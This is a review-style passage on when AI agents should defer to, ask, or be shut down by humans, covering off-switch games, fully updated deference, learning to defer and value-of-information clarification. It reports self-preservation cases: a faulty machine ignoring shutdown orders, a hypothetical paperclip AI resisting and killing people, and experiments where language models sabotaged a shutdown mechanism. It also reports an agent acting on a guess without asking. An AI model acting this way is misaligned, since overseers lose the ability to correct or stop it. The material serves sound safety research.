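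Mistakes matter less if people make them mainly when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model such a person with the same S-shaped curve that reward models use for comparisons. If the robot's belief is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain from deferring becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $P(C)$ is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first term outweighs this loss only if the robot is uncertain enough and her decisions respond strongly enough to $U$.

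Deferring also differs from learning, because a robot that defers commits itself to the person's answer, while one that only listens can still choose what to do. In Neth's calculation for the hotel with a 2% error rate, deferring is worth slightly less than the 40 points for booking without asking. Listening and then choosing is worth exactly 40, because even after a "no" the robot expects a small gain from the hotel and books it anyway. Good's theorem gives an ideal robot a reason to hear a person's answer before choosing, but no reason to commit to following it.

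Some robots may prefer not to consult humans. Neth points out that agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes can prefer to avoid free information, because it might mislead them. Conservative planners do this, so combining conservative planning with deferral could weaken a robot's incentive to ask. Good's theorem also fails for an agent that suspects it might update its beliefs incorrectly, and an advanced agent would have reason to suspect this, since exact updating is computationally intractable.

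### When each side has private information

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

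| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. She refuses on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, so the overall average is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This raises the average to 1.75, because legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, where she would have refused it. Under the best policy for both of them, the assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking the user, even though she is perfectly rational.

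If the assistant could tell the user which type of code it had, she would decide every case correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed, or if its observations add nothing to the user's. If the user's observations add nothing to the assistant's, it never needs to defer. In some games between these extremes, seemingly helpful changes, such as giving the user more information or allowing a limited exchange of messages, make the best policy defer less.

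The user and the assistant in this game have identical payoffs, so bypassing her leaves her better off on average. If the assistant's payoffs were wrong, it would be bypassing the person who could have caught the error. *Human Control* (2023) gives sufficient conditions for such a machine to shut down when it should. Two of these conditions are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine has access to what she has observed.

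### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tests what happens if the machine has a programming error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to maximize a reward that only the person knows. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 point, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the machine value the risky action at 2 or 54 instead.

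The faulty machine is still very uncertain about the person's preferences, with a standard deviation of 26 points. But it rates the risky action as better in both cases, as it did the action worth 2 or 62, so it ignores an order to shut down. The person then loses 50 points in 5% of games. That lowers her average result by 2.5 points, more than the 2 points she can gain at most.

Hard-coding the machine to obey the shutdown order solves this version of the problem. The person can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine disobeys, which earns an average of 0.9 points. But a faulty machine will bypass the off switch if it can. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because a machine without the error would shut down too.

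Checking the machine's predictions may not reveal such faults. Suppose the machine treats two different actions as the same one. It can correctly predict that the person will choose "that action" every time, pass the check, and keep performing the worse of the two. Carey therefore calls for a small shutdown module that developers can verify separately and that works even if the reward function or prior contains large errors. The rest of the machine must have no incentive to remove this module.

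Neth argues that wrong beliefs undermine the original appeal of the off-switch game. Designers hoped that if a robot always deferred, they would not have to specify its reward correctly. But when people's signals can be misleading, whether the robot defers depends on its prior beliefs about their preferences, which may be just as hard to specify.

### Fully updated deference

Even a machine without errors in its code may defer only for a while. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about $U$ only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide. Once a machine has learned all it can about what people want, it has no further reason to defer to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem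 of fully updated deference.

Scott Alexander (2022), in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, illustrates the problem with a machine that is certain it wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color but unsure which color that is. Suppose it considers three colors equally likely and assigns 100 points to paperclips in the right color and 0 to the rest. Guessing is then worth about 33 points on average. If people shut the machine down, they will make few paperclips but many other things in their favorite color. The machine values that outcome at, say, 50 points.

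With only these two options, the machine would accept being shut down. But it can also score 100 points by resisting, asking people for their favorite color, and using the answer. In Alexander's story, people answer "red", and the machine kills them and makes red paperclips.

The machine really doesn't know which color the paperclips should be, and a single question would settle it. This uncertainty is decision-relevant by the machine's own values, since the answer changes what it makes. The answer makes no difference to the people, who die whatever the color. Doubt about whether to make paperclips at all might have protected them, but the machine has none. The office assistant has the same problem when it asks about the file format but deletes the folder without asking.

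If the machine can foresee that it will learn people's preferences and then act on them, it has a reason to resist being shut down even before it finishes learning.

Alexander also published an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell objected that the machine in the story gives zero probability to every goal except paperclips of some color. He said a well-designed machine would start with broad, weak beliefs, and would act cautiously and ask permission while it still had something to learn. He also applied the off-switch argument to observing people, saying the machine should let them veto being observed unless observation is guaranteed to be harmless. He added that if the machine settled on slightly wrong values that still gave people 99.9% of the achievable benefit, they would probably be far better off than through their own efforts.

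Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops learning once further evidence is not worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. It then maximizes the average of the remaining possibilities. He expects this average to be far from human values under any learning rule anyone can currently state. A perfect rule would produce a machine that nobody needs to shut down, but if the developers got one line wrong, the machine would not let them correct it.

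Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, argued that the problem mostly comes from a bad prior. Suppose people's true values are among the possibilities the machine considers, and it resists shutdown because it expects to serve people better than they could serve themselves. Shutting it down would then be a loss for them unless the machine's belief is false, and more capable machines should have fewer false beliefs. Vendrov acknowledged that developers might select systems more for effective action than for true beliefs.

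Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning rewards from comparisons, answered that many researchers want machines to accept correction because they don't expect to get the learning procedure right. Uncertainty about values doesn't remove the need to get it right, because once the machine has learned enough, the outcome again depends on the procedure. He also thought that realistic uncertainty about human wishes was very unlikely to cause the worst outcomes, since people obviously don't want to be killed. If so, more uncertainty about human wishes would do little to prevent those outcomes.

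Russell and Vendrov show that a machine can stop deferring without causing harm if its beliefs allow for something close to people's true values and it interprets the evidence correctly. Yudkowsky and Christiano show that uncertainty offers no lasting protection if either condition fails. Carey's sign error is a simple example. The exchange doesn't settle how likely failure is. Yudkowsky is judging the state of research when he expects every available rule to end far from human values, and Russell's figure of 99.9% is an assumption about the size of the error.

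### Comparing the machine with the person

Developers of current AI agents face the more immediate problem of when a system should hand over a decision. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small language model proposes each action, and the system calculates an uncertainty score for that action. If the score is above a threshold, a larger model chooses the action instead. Dong and colleagues call confidence thresholds brittle because developers have to tune them for each task.

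Research on "learning to defer" also considers how well the recipient would decide. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem, which researchers have since extended to choosing among several experts. In Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), a classifier should hand over a case only if its own expected error is higher than the expert's. With different stakes and a cost $c$ for asking, the rule becomes

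$$\text{defer if}\quad L_{\text{human}}(x) + c \;<\; L_{\text{machine}}(x)$$

where each $L$ is the loss to expect if that party decides case $x$.

This rule is equivalent to a confidence threshold if all mistakes are equally bad and the person is equally reliable in every case, because the machine's expected loss then depends only on its confidence. The two rules can disagree when the stakes or the person's knowledge varies. The table below compares them for the office assistant, with the same 90% threshold and half-point penalty for asking as before.

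| Decision | Confidence | Assistant's expected loss | Manager's expected loss plus cost of asking | Threshold rule | Loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report format | 50% | 0.1 | 0.5 | Ask | Guess |
| Delete folder; manager knows what it holds | 99.5% | 5 | 0.5 | Delete | Ask |
| Delete folder; manager knows no more than the assistant | 99.5% | 5 | 5.5 | Delete | Delete |
| Choose between two suppliers; manager knows no more | 50% | 10 | 10.5 | Ask | Choose |

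Even when a decision is important, doubt can be a poor reason to ask a person who has the same doubt, as in the supplier example. When the manager doesn't know what the folder holds, neither rule protects the backups. The assistant would have to look inside the folder or archive it, and the rule doesn't consider those options because it compares only two decision makers. The rule also depends on accurate estimates, so an overconfident assistant may still delete the folder without asking.

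A system can learn the deferral rule from examples that include both the correct answer and the expert's decision. Standard training methods can't directly minimize the number of mistakes, so Mozannar and Sontag use a smoother loss that generalizes the usual one for classifiers. They prove that minimizing this loss gives the best deferral rule. Their proof assumes the system can learn any function, so a limited model trained on finite data may still learn a worse rule.

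Agents that take many steps need a similar comparison at each one. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, recommend estimating the "intervention advantage" of an action $i$, such as asking a person, given the history $h$ of the task so far:

$$A_i(h) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{do } i,\, h] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue},\, h]$$

If a machine is as likely to make a mistake by sending an email as by opening a file, it may have more reason to ask before sending the email, because a sent email is harder to undo.

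An agent can also misjudge a whole task even when its confidence in each step is correct. Suppose two steps depend on the same coin flip, and the agent correctly gives each a 50% chance of success. Multiplying these gives 25%, but the chance that both succeed is 50% if they need the same side of the coin and zero if they need opposite sides. In experiments with four language models, Lin and colleagues found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Stated confidence may therefore be of little use in deciding when an agent should defer.

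### Delegating to an imperfect agent

People face the reverse problem when they decide how much to leave to a machine. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that delegation depends on a balance between how closely the agent's goals match the person's (alignment), how good its beliefs are (accuracy) and which options are open to it (reach). Imperfect alignment need not rule out delegation, since many people hire financial advisers even though they want lower fees than the advisers do.

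In one example, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 points with equal probability. Opening it is worth 2 points on average, so she always does. Bob gets to look in another box first, which rules out one of the three values. If Bob shared her goals, letting him decide would earn her 2.33 points on average. But half the time he values opening the box at 4 points more than she does, and half the time at 3 points less. Letting him decide therefore earns her only 1.92 points on average, so she should decide for herself.

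Delegating to a misaligned agent can still be worthwhile if the agent has more options. In another example, Alice and Bob share the same goals and beliefs, but Alice can open only three boxes, while Bob can also open two others that always contain a gain. He averages 1.9 points per box and she averages 0.67, so Alice would benefit from delegating even if Bob kept a point each time. However, having more options can also lead to harm, because some of them may be much worse.

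Letting an agent make every possible decision requires much more. If Alice and Bob have the same values, Herrmann and colleagues show, using an earlier theorem, that she must trust his estimates completely:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{Alice}}\big[X \mid \mathbb{E}_{\text{Bob}}[X] \ge t\big] \;\ge\; t$$

for every quantity $X$ and every number $t$. In other words, whenever she learns that Bob expects at least $t$, she must expect at least $t$ too. If their values may differ, her preferences between actions must also agree with his once she learns what he believes and wants.

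Delegating a limited set of decisions requires less agreement. Suppose Alice has to bet on rain, and Bob's forecasts always lean the right way but stay between 40% and 60%. She would do well to let him choose, even though he will turn down some bets that she would accept if she knew his forecast. A manager could likewise let the office assistant choose file formats without letting it delete folders. People can learn which decisions to delegate by trial and error, but Herrmann and colleagues warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

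### Idealized agents and trained models

These theorems concern idealized agents and do not describe how developers currently train language models. The robot in the off-switch game has a probability distribution over a person's values, updates it by Bayes' rule, and picks the option with the highest expected value. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer architecture, the usual design for language models, obviously corresponds to this procedure. Herrmann and colleagues accept that neural networks rarely fit their assumptions. They offer their results as a benchmark and expect delegation to be harder still when nobody can inspect an agent's goals.

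*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) compares the theory with training on human preferences. It proves that if people are boundedly rational, a machine must explicitly represent its uncertainty about their utilities to remain under their supervision. Standard reward models do not represent this uncertainty.

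The usual comparisons also force people to choose between two answers even when they can't say which is better, so they may choose differently if asked again. A machine that assumes they always have a preference treats this inconsistency as human error, and so has less reason to defer.

Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which the language models Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority, than when it was in the user's message.

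Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no gain from finishing the task could outweigh it. A machine with this priority would not need to be uncertain about people's wishes in order to stop. However, they note that such a priority is hard to learn from preference data.

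## Choosing which questions to ask people

People can answer only a limited number of questions, whether they are comparing responses to train a reward model or clarifying a request for an agent, so a system that consults them has to choose which questions to ask. When the system uses the answers to learn a reward function, researchers call this problem active reward learning.

### Informative but useless answers

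Suppose a travel assistant represents its user's preferences as a set of weights $w$ on features such as price, airline and arrival time. It has a probability distribution over $w$, based on the answers $\mathcal{D}$ so far. The standard rule selects the question $Q$ whose answer $q$ should reduce the entropy of this distribution the most:

$$Q^* = \arg\max_Q\; \Big( H[w \mid \mathcal{D}] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[H[w \mid \mathcal{D}, Q, q]\big] \Big)$$

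The quantity in brackets is the information gain, which BALD also measures. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) reports that this rule recovered the weights and predicted people's answers better than earlier rules. The rule's weakness is that every bit of information about $w$ counts the same, whether or not it could affect a decision.

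*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an answer can provide a lot of information without helping an agent choose better. In its example, an agent earns 1 point if it correctly predicts $X$, the result of a fair coin flip. A second unknown, $W$, is unrelated to the coin and equally likely to take any of $K$ values. Learning $X$ provides $\log 2$ of information and raises the best expected reward from 1/2 to 1, while learning $W$ provides $\log K$ and leaves the reward at 1/2. If $K$ is 1,024, $W$ provides 10 bits and $X$ provides 1, so an agent following the standard rule of asking the most informative question asks about $W$.

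The same thing can happen to the travel assistant. If the only two flights are on the same airline but arrive at different times, asking which airline the user prefers may reveal a lot about the user, but only asking about their arrival deadline can help the assistant choose a flight.

Ellis and colleagues point out two more sources of waste. The rule counts a weight that affects only a few plans as much as one that affects nearly all of them. It also ignores where the system will use the reward, so a robot that learns in a simulator may ask about situations it will never meet outside the simulator.

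### Comparing the plans that might be best

Nils Wilde and colleagues proposed in 2020 to look for two reward functions that are both plausible and would lead to costly mistakes if the system confused them. If $\xi_a$ is the best plan under weights $w_a$, and $R_a$ is the reward under those weights, the system searches for the pair that maximizes

$$P(w_a \mid \mathcal{D})\, P(w_b \mid \mathcal{D})\, \Big( \underbrace{R_a(\xi_a) - R_a(\xi_b)}_{\text{regret if } w_a \text{ is true}} + \underbrace{R_b(\xi_b) - R_b(\xi_a)}_{\text{regret if } w_b \text{ is true}} \Big)$$

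and asks the person to choose between $\xi_a$ and $\xi_b$.

Suppose the office assistant considers three reward functions. There is a 50% chance that the manager wants a short report and doesn't need the old exports, a 40% chance that she wants a long report and doesn't need them, and a 10% chance that she wants a short report and does need them. The wrong length loses 1 point, keeping unneeded exports loses 10, and deleting needed ones loses 100. Comparing a short report with a long one scores 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. Comparing deleting the exports with keeping them, with a short report in both cases, scores 0.5 × 0.1 × 110 = 5.5, so the assistant asks about the exports. Under the standard rule it would ask about the length, because that answer provides 0.97 bits of information and the answer about the exports only 0.47.

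Ellis and colleagues report that this rule is better than information gain at finding the best plan. However, the system must be able to compute the best plan for any reward function, which is often impractical. It also can only ask people to compare complete plans.

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, allow other kinds of question, such as a rating of a single object. Their system draws reward functions from its beliefs and finds a good policy for each, which gives it a set of policies that might be best. If $G(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ would earn, the system then takes two steps:

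$$\pi_1, \pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi, \pi'} H\big[G(\pi) - G(\pi') \mid \mathcal{D}\big] \qquad\quad Q^* = \arg\max_Q\; I\big(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\, q \mid Q, \mathcal{D}\big)$$

It picks the two policies whose difference in reward is most uncertain, then asks the question that reveals the most about that difference.

In one illustration, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. It can move only four steps, and walls limit its routes. Only two plans might be best. Both collect a cherry and leave a pear behind, but one also collects an apple and the other collects corn. The difference in value between the plans is therefore the value of the apple minus the value of the corn. If the robot's beliefs about these two values are independent, each with a variance of 1, the difference has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple lowers this to 1, while a rating of the cherry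 leaves it at 2. The robot therefore needs ratings of only the apple and the corn, not all four foods.

In one of Lindner and colleagues' tests of the method, a swimming or four-legged robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a simulated expert rated clips of movement. After 20 ratings, the method's average regret was 2.4 for the swimmer and 2.2 for the four-legged robot, compared with 13.3 and 17.2 under the standard rule. Choosing clips at random did no worse than the standard rule. The new method's reward model was accurate where the robot's choice depended on it, though not necessarily more accurate overall.

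The gains were less consistent elsewhere. In a driving simulation, the method was only slightly better than information gain. On eight standard robot tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, it learned good policies faster on average but did worse than random selection on a few. It also needed far more computing time because it kept training new candidate policies. The corridor tasks took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler rules.

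### Learning the reward only as far as it affects behavior

Ellis and colleagues let the designer decide what it means for two reward functions to be equivalent. The designer supplies a function $f(R_w, R_{w'})$ that is high when the two lead to similar behavior, and the system asks

$$Q^* = \arg\max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\mathbb{E}_{w, w' \sim P(\cdot \mid \mathcal{D}, Q, q)}\big[f(R_w, R_{w'})\big]\Big]$$

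In words, the system asks the question after which two reward functions drawn at random from its beliefs should agree most closely.

Suppose the travel assistant doesn't know whether its user prefers a certain airline or whether the user has to arrive by noon, with even odds on each. Both available flights are on that airline. Let $f$ be 1 if two reward functions select the same flight and 0 otherwise. Either answer would provide 1 bit of information, so the standard rule ranks the two questions equally. But for two reward functions drawn at random, $f$ averages 0.5 after an answer about the airline and 1 after an answer about the deadline.

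The standard rule is a special case in which $f$ is the logarithm of the probability the system assigns to $w$. Ellis and colleagues instead tried measures of whether two reward functions predict the same answers, rank plans alike, or differ only in ways that never change the best policy. Their method beat information gain by up to 85% at learning rewards that transfer to new settings, in tests on a synthetic task, a simulated assistive robot and a language dataset. The choice of $f$ also determines whether stakes count, since the simple 0-or-1 version above gives a disagreement about a missed flight the same weight as one about a seat.

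Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim for a policy that is reliable instead of merely good on average. Its regret should be at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The system learns from demonstrations by an expert who makes mistakes, and it chooses the situation $s_0$ in which the expert should start:

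$$s_0^* = \arg\max_{s_0}\; I(\tau;\, E \mid s_0, \mathcal{D})$$

Here $\tau$ is the demonstration. For every state and alternative action, $E$ records whether the system's current choice is at least as good, slightly worse, or worse by at least $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Under this rule, once the system has established that one action is better than another, learning how much better adds nothing.

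Earlier rules can choose badly. One of them asks for demonstrations in the states where the expert's action is hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues built a small grid map with a jail that nobody can leave. All actions in the jail are equally useless, so the expert picks among them at random, and a system using the earlier rule asks for demonstrations there forever. With the new rule, the system learned the best policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. So did a system that maximized information about the reward, because demonstrations in the jail give no information about it.

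On a map of 100 states where every trip began in one of two places, a version of the new rule that gave more weight to frequently visited states reached zero regret within 50 queries and did much better than maximizing information about the reward. Without those weights, the new rule did about as well as maximizing information about the reward. On a map of 64 states where trips could begin anywhere, learning about the reward and learning about regret were almost equally useful, because nearly every part of the reward affected some trip.

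Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the expected number of queries needed for a reliable policy, the first such guarantee for experts who make mistakes. The bound is far too loose for planning. It is more than a trillion queries for a problem with 100 states, four actions, an expert about as skilled as the one in the experiment, a discount factor of 0.9, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1.

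### Agents that ask for clarification

A language-model agent can apply the same reasoning to a single request. *Value of Information* (Dong and colleagues, January 2026) describes an agent that rates each possible question by its value of information, which is how much its answer is expected to improve the agent's decision. The language model assigns probabilities to the user's possible intentions, predicts the likely answers to each question, and estimates how each answer would change those probabilities. The agent asks the highest-value question until no question's value exceeds a fixed penalty for asking, and then it acts.

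One experiment combined two guessing games to test whether the agent responded to stakes. Identifying one of 100 animals earned 1 point, and identifying one of 15 medical conditions from a real patient's conversation with a doctor earned 10. A question that raises the chance of a correct guess by two percentage points adds an expected 0.02 points in the animal game and 0.2 in the medical one. If asking a question deducts 0.05 points, the agent should ask such a question only in the medical game. A confidence threshold can't account for this difference, and in one example the agent kept asking about the patient for several rounds after a threshold rule would have stopped.

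The agent matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 conditions, which also covered flight recommendations and online shopping. The comparison was demanding because Dong and colleagues had tuned the competing methods but not their own. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the agent averaged 5.01 points on the combined games, compared with 3.65 for the best competitor. It did worse than the best competitor at the two highest penalties. At 0.20 per question it averaged −0.96, whereas asking no questions would have scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates would not expect asking to lower its score, so this one probably overestimated the value of some answers. Its probabilities were also less well calibrated for diagnoses than for animals.

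Users can often correct an agent without being asked. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include this possibility by comparing two values:

$$V^{\text{ask}} = \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{act}}_{\text{after answer}}\big] - C_{\text{question}} - C_{\text{answer}} \qquad\quad V^{\text{act}} = R_{\text{now}} + \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{after correction}} - C_{\text{correction}}\big]$$

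The assistant asks only if $V^{\text{ask}}$ is higher than the value of acting without asking. Suppose the right report format is worth 0.2 points, and answering a question or correcting a wrong guess takes 0.05 points' worth of the manager's time. Asking first yields 0.15 points. Guessing yields 0.175 on average, because the manager has to correct only half the guesses. A correction can't restore a deleted folder, so the chance of being corrected later gives the assistant no reason to delete first.

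In a household simulation, an agent prepared meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The new method satisfied 56–59% of these preferences when the language model had example users in its prompt. A model trained specifically for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, agents that used information gain or an entropy threshold were nearly as accurate as the new method, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a test with a smaller model, letting users correct answers reduced the combined number of questions and corrections only for the new method.

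More computation alone did not produce the same behavior. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions when their reasoning effort was set above low. The models seemed to spend the extra effort improving their answer to the request as they had understood it.

The work by Huang and colleagues, from October 2026, also considers whether the agent can use an answer. In the coin example, an agent that follows the answer gains half a point by asking about $X$, while one that ignores the answer gains nothing. They therefore define a question's value relative to the agent's current policy $\pi$:

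$$g_\pi(h, z) = Q^\pi(h, z) - V^\pi(h)$$

$Q^\pi(h,z)$ is the expected result if the agent asks about topic $z$ after conversation $h$, and $V^\pi(h)$ is the expected result if it continues as usual, which may include asking questions it chooses itself. The value of asking about $z$ is the difference, $Q^\pi(h,z) - V^\pi(h)$. It can be negative even if there is no penalty for asking, because the agent may misuse the answer.

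To measure the value of a question, Huang and colleagues ran each task several times from the same point with the same simulated user, with and without the question. They used the results to train both the agent and a small model that predicts this value. They repeated the measurements during training because asking becomes more useful as the agent gets better at using answers, and less useful as it gets better at managing without them. When they stopped updating the predictions after the start of training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

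With a 4-billion-parameter model, the method had the highest average score in all ten test settings. It completed 63.7% of travel tasks, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. It correctly identified whether a request was missing information 84.0% of the time, compared with 77.5%. In several other settings, the lead was no larger than the variation between training runs.

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues used information gain to guide which questions the agent tried during training. Compared with no guide, this improved results in four of six settings but lowered them by 3.3 and 2.0 points in the other two, which simulated customer service for an airline and a telecom company. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task. Using their own measure as the guide gave the best average in all six settings.

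### Sharing one person's attention

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on which other agents are waiting for answers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that work for one person, each missing a piece of information. In each period, an agent can search its records or work on other parts of its task. It can also submit a question and keep working while it waits. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

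They prove that no score computed for each agent separately can always put the questions in the best order. In their example, delay causes the largest loss for agent A, but A has a 75% chance of finding the answer in its records. The loss is a quarter as large for B, which has a 10% chance of finding its answer, and an eighth as large for C, which can only get its answer by asking. The table shows the expected total loss for each choice of which agent the person answers first.

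| Agents waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A. If C joins them, the person should answer B instead, even though A and B haven't changed. A can search in the meantime and will probably find its own answer, which leaves the person free to answer C.

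Wang and colleagues estimate the cost of sharing by solving the problem exactly for each agent and each pair of agents, then adding up the delays that pairs impose on each other. If two agents have no other work and can only ask, sharing the person adds

$$\Delta_{ij} = \frac{\min(w_i, w_j)}{a}$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the agents' costs of delay per period and $a$ is the chance that the person is available. If the costs are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, sharing adds 2 points.

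In 864 simulated cases with three or four agents, the average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. It was 18–31% below the cost of three simple rules, such as always asking or searching once before asking. Most of this gain came from weighing searches against questions. Taking account of the sharing saved only 1.1% on average compared with a policy that weighed them for each agent separately, though this rose to 12.1% with 48 agents. In a test with language-model agents choosing suppliers, it saved 11.2% over that policy when the person was rarely available and searching had a high cost. That figure comes from ten cases with widely varying results, but it is close to the 9.4% the model had predicted.

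Asking fewer questions is not always better. Wang and colleagues show that giving an agent more work to do while it waits for an answer can make it ask sooner, because waiting no longer wastes time. In one of their examples, the agent follows the best possible policy, and one extra unit of work raises its chance of needing the person's answer from 50% to 75%.

### When the task changes

A system that asks only what its current decision requires learns little else. The food-collecting robot never learns what the pear is worth. If someone removes a wall and brings the pear within reach, its two ratings may no longer be enough to choose the best route. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalizes, and they suggest choosing questions that help across a range of environments. Ellis and colleagues let the designer measure agreement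 on the situations where the system will be used. This works if the designer can predict those situations.

How much this matters depends on whether the system can ask again. A robot that keeps its probability distribution remains uncertain about the pear and can ask for a rating when the wall comes down. The danger is greater if developers keep only the average reward and reuse it for new tasks, because the average includes a value for the pear but doesn't show that nobody rated it.

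### Harms the agent does not consider

An agent assigns no value to asking about a possibility it does not represent, and some of these methods represent only a few possibilities. On the factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had a language model propose five possible intentions behind each request. Huang and colleagues trained agents that can ask their own questions, but the model that guides them chooses from a list of topics that a separate component prepares.

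Training can also remove doubts that an agent needs. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had to choose between answering, using a tool, asking the user and admitting that it couldn't help. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these choices raised its accuracy from 69% to 72%, but the proportion of cases they classed as wrong decisions with low uncertainty rose from 34.5% to 70.2%. They then added a reward for being less certain of wrong choices than of right ones, which raised accuracy to 81% and separated the two kinds of choice more clearly. This method needs training examples with known correct choices, so it gives no direct protection against a harm the examples leave out.

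Agents may also act on a guess when they could have checked or asked, as the coding agent at PocketOS did by its own account. Better estimates of an answer's value don't help if the agent never considers asking. Developers can instead require approval for certain actions, such as deleting files, even when the agent sees no need to ask. This requirement leads to some needless questions and covers only the actions that someone thought to list.

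### Tired and careless answers

Most of these methods treat the person as equally reliable from the first question to the last. Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct, and Bajgar and colleagues assume a fixed level of skill. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question and describe measuring the real mental effort of answering as an open problem. They warn that frequent questions can frustrate users and erode their trust. The language-model agents in all four projects got their answers from simulated or scripted users, who don't get tired.

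Suppose the manager is as likely to call a needed folder useless as to call a useless one needed. Before asking her, the office assistant puts the chance that the folder holds needed backups at 0.5%, and an answer certain to be correct would be worth 5 points. Her answer is worth 4.3 points if she is wrong 5% of the time and 2.0 points if she is wrong 20% of the time. If she is wrong more than a third of the time, her answer is worth nothing, because the assistant should run the script whatever she says.

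If a day of questions about file formats raises a person's error rate from 5% to 20%, her next answer about a folder is worth 2.2 points less. That is more than 20 times the 0.1 points the assistant gains by learning the right format for one report. An agent will miss this loss if it uses a fixed penalty per question or estimates the value of each question separately.
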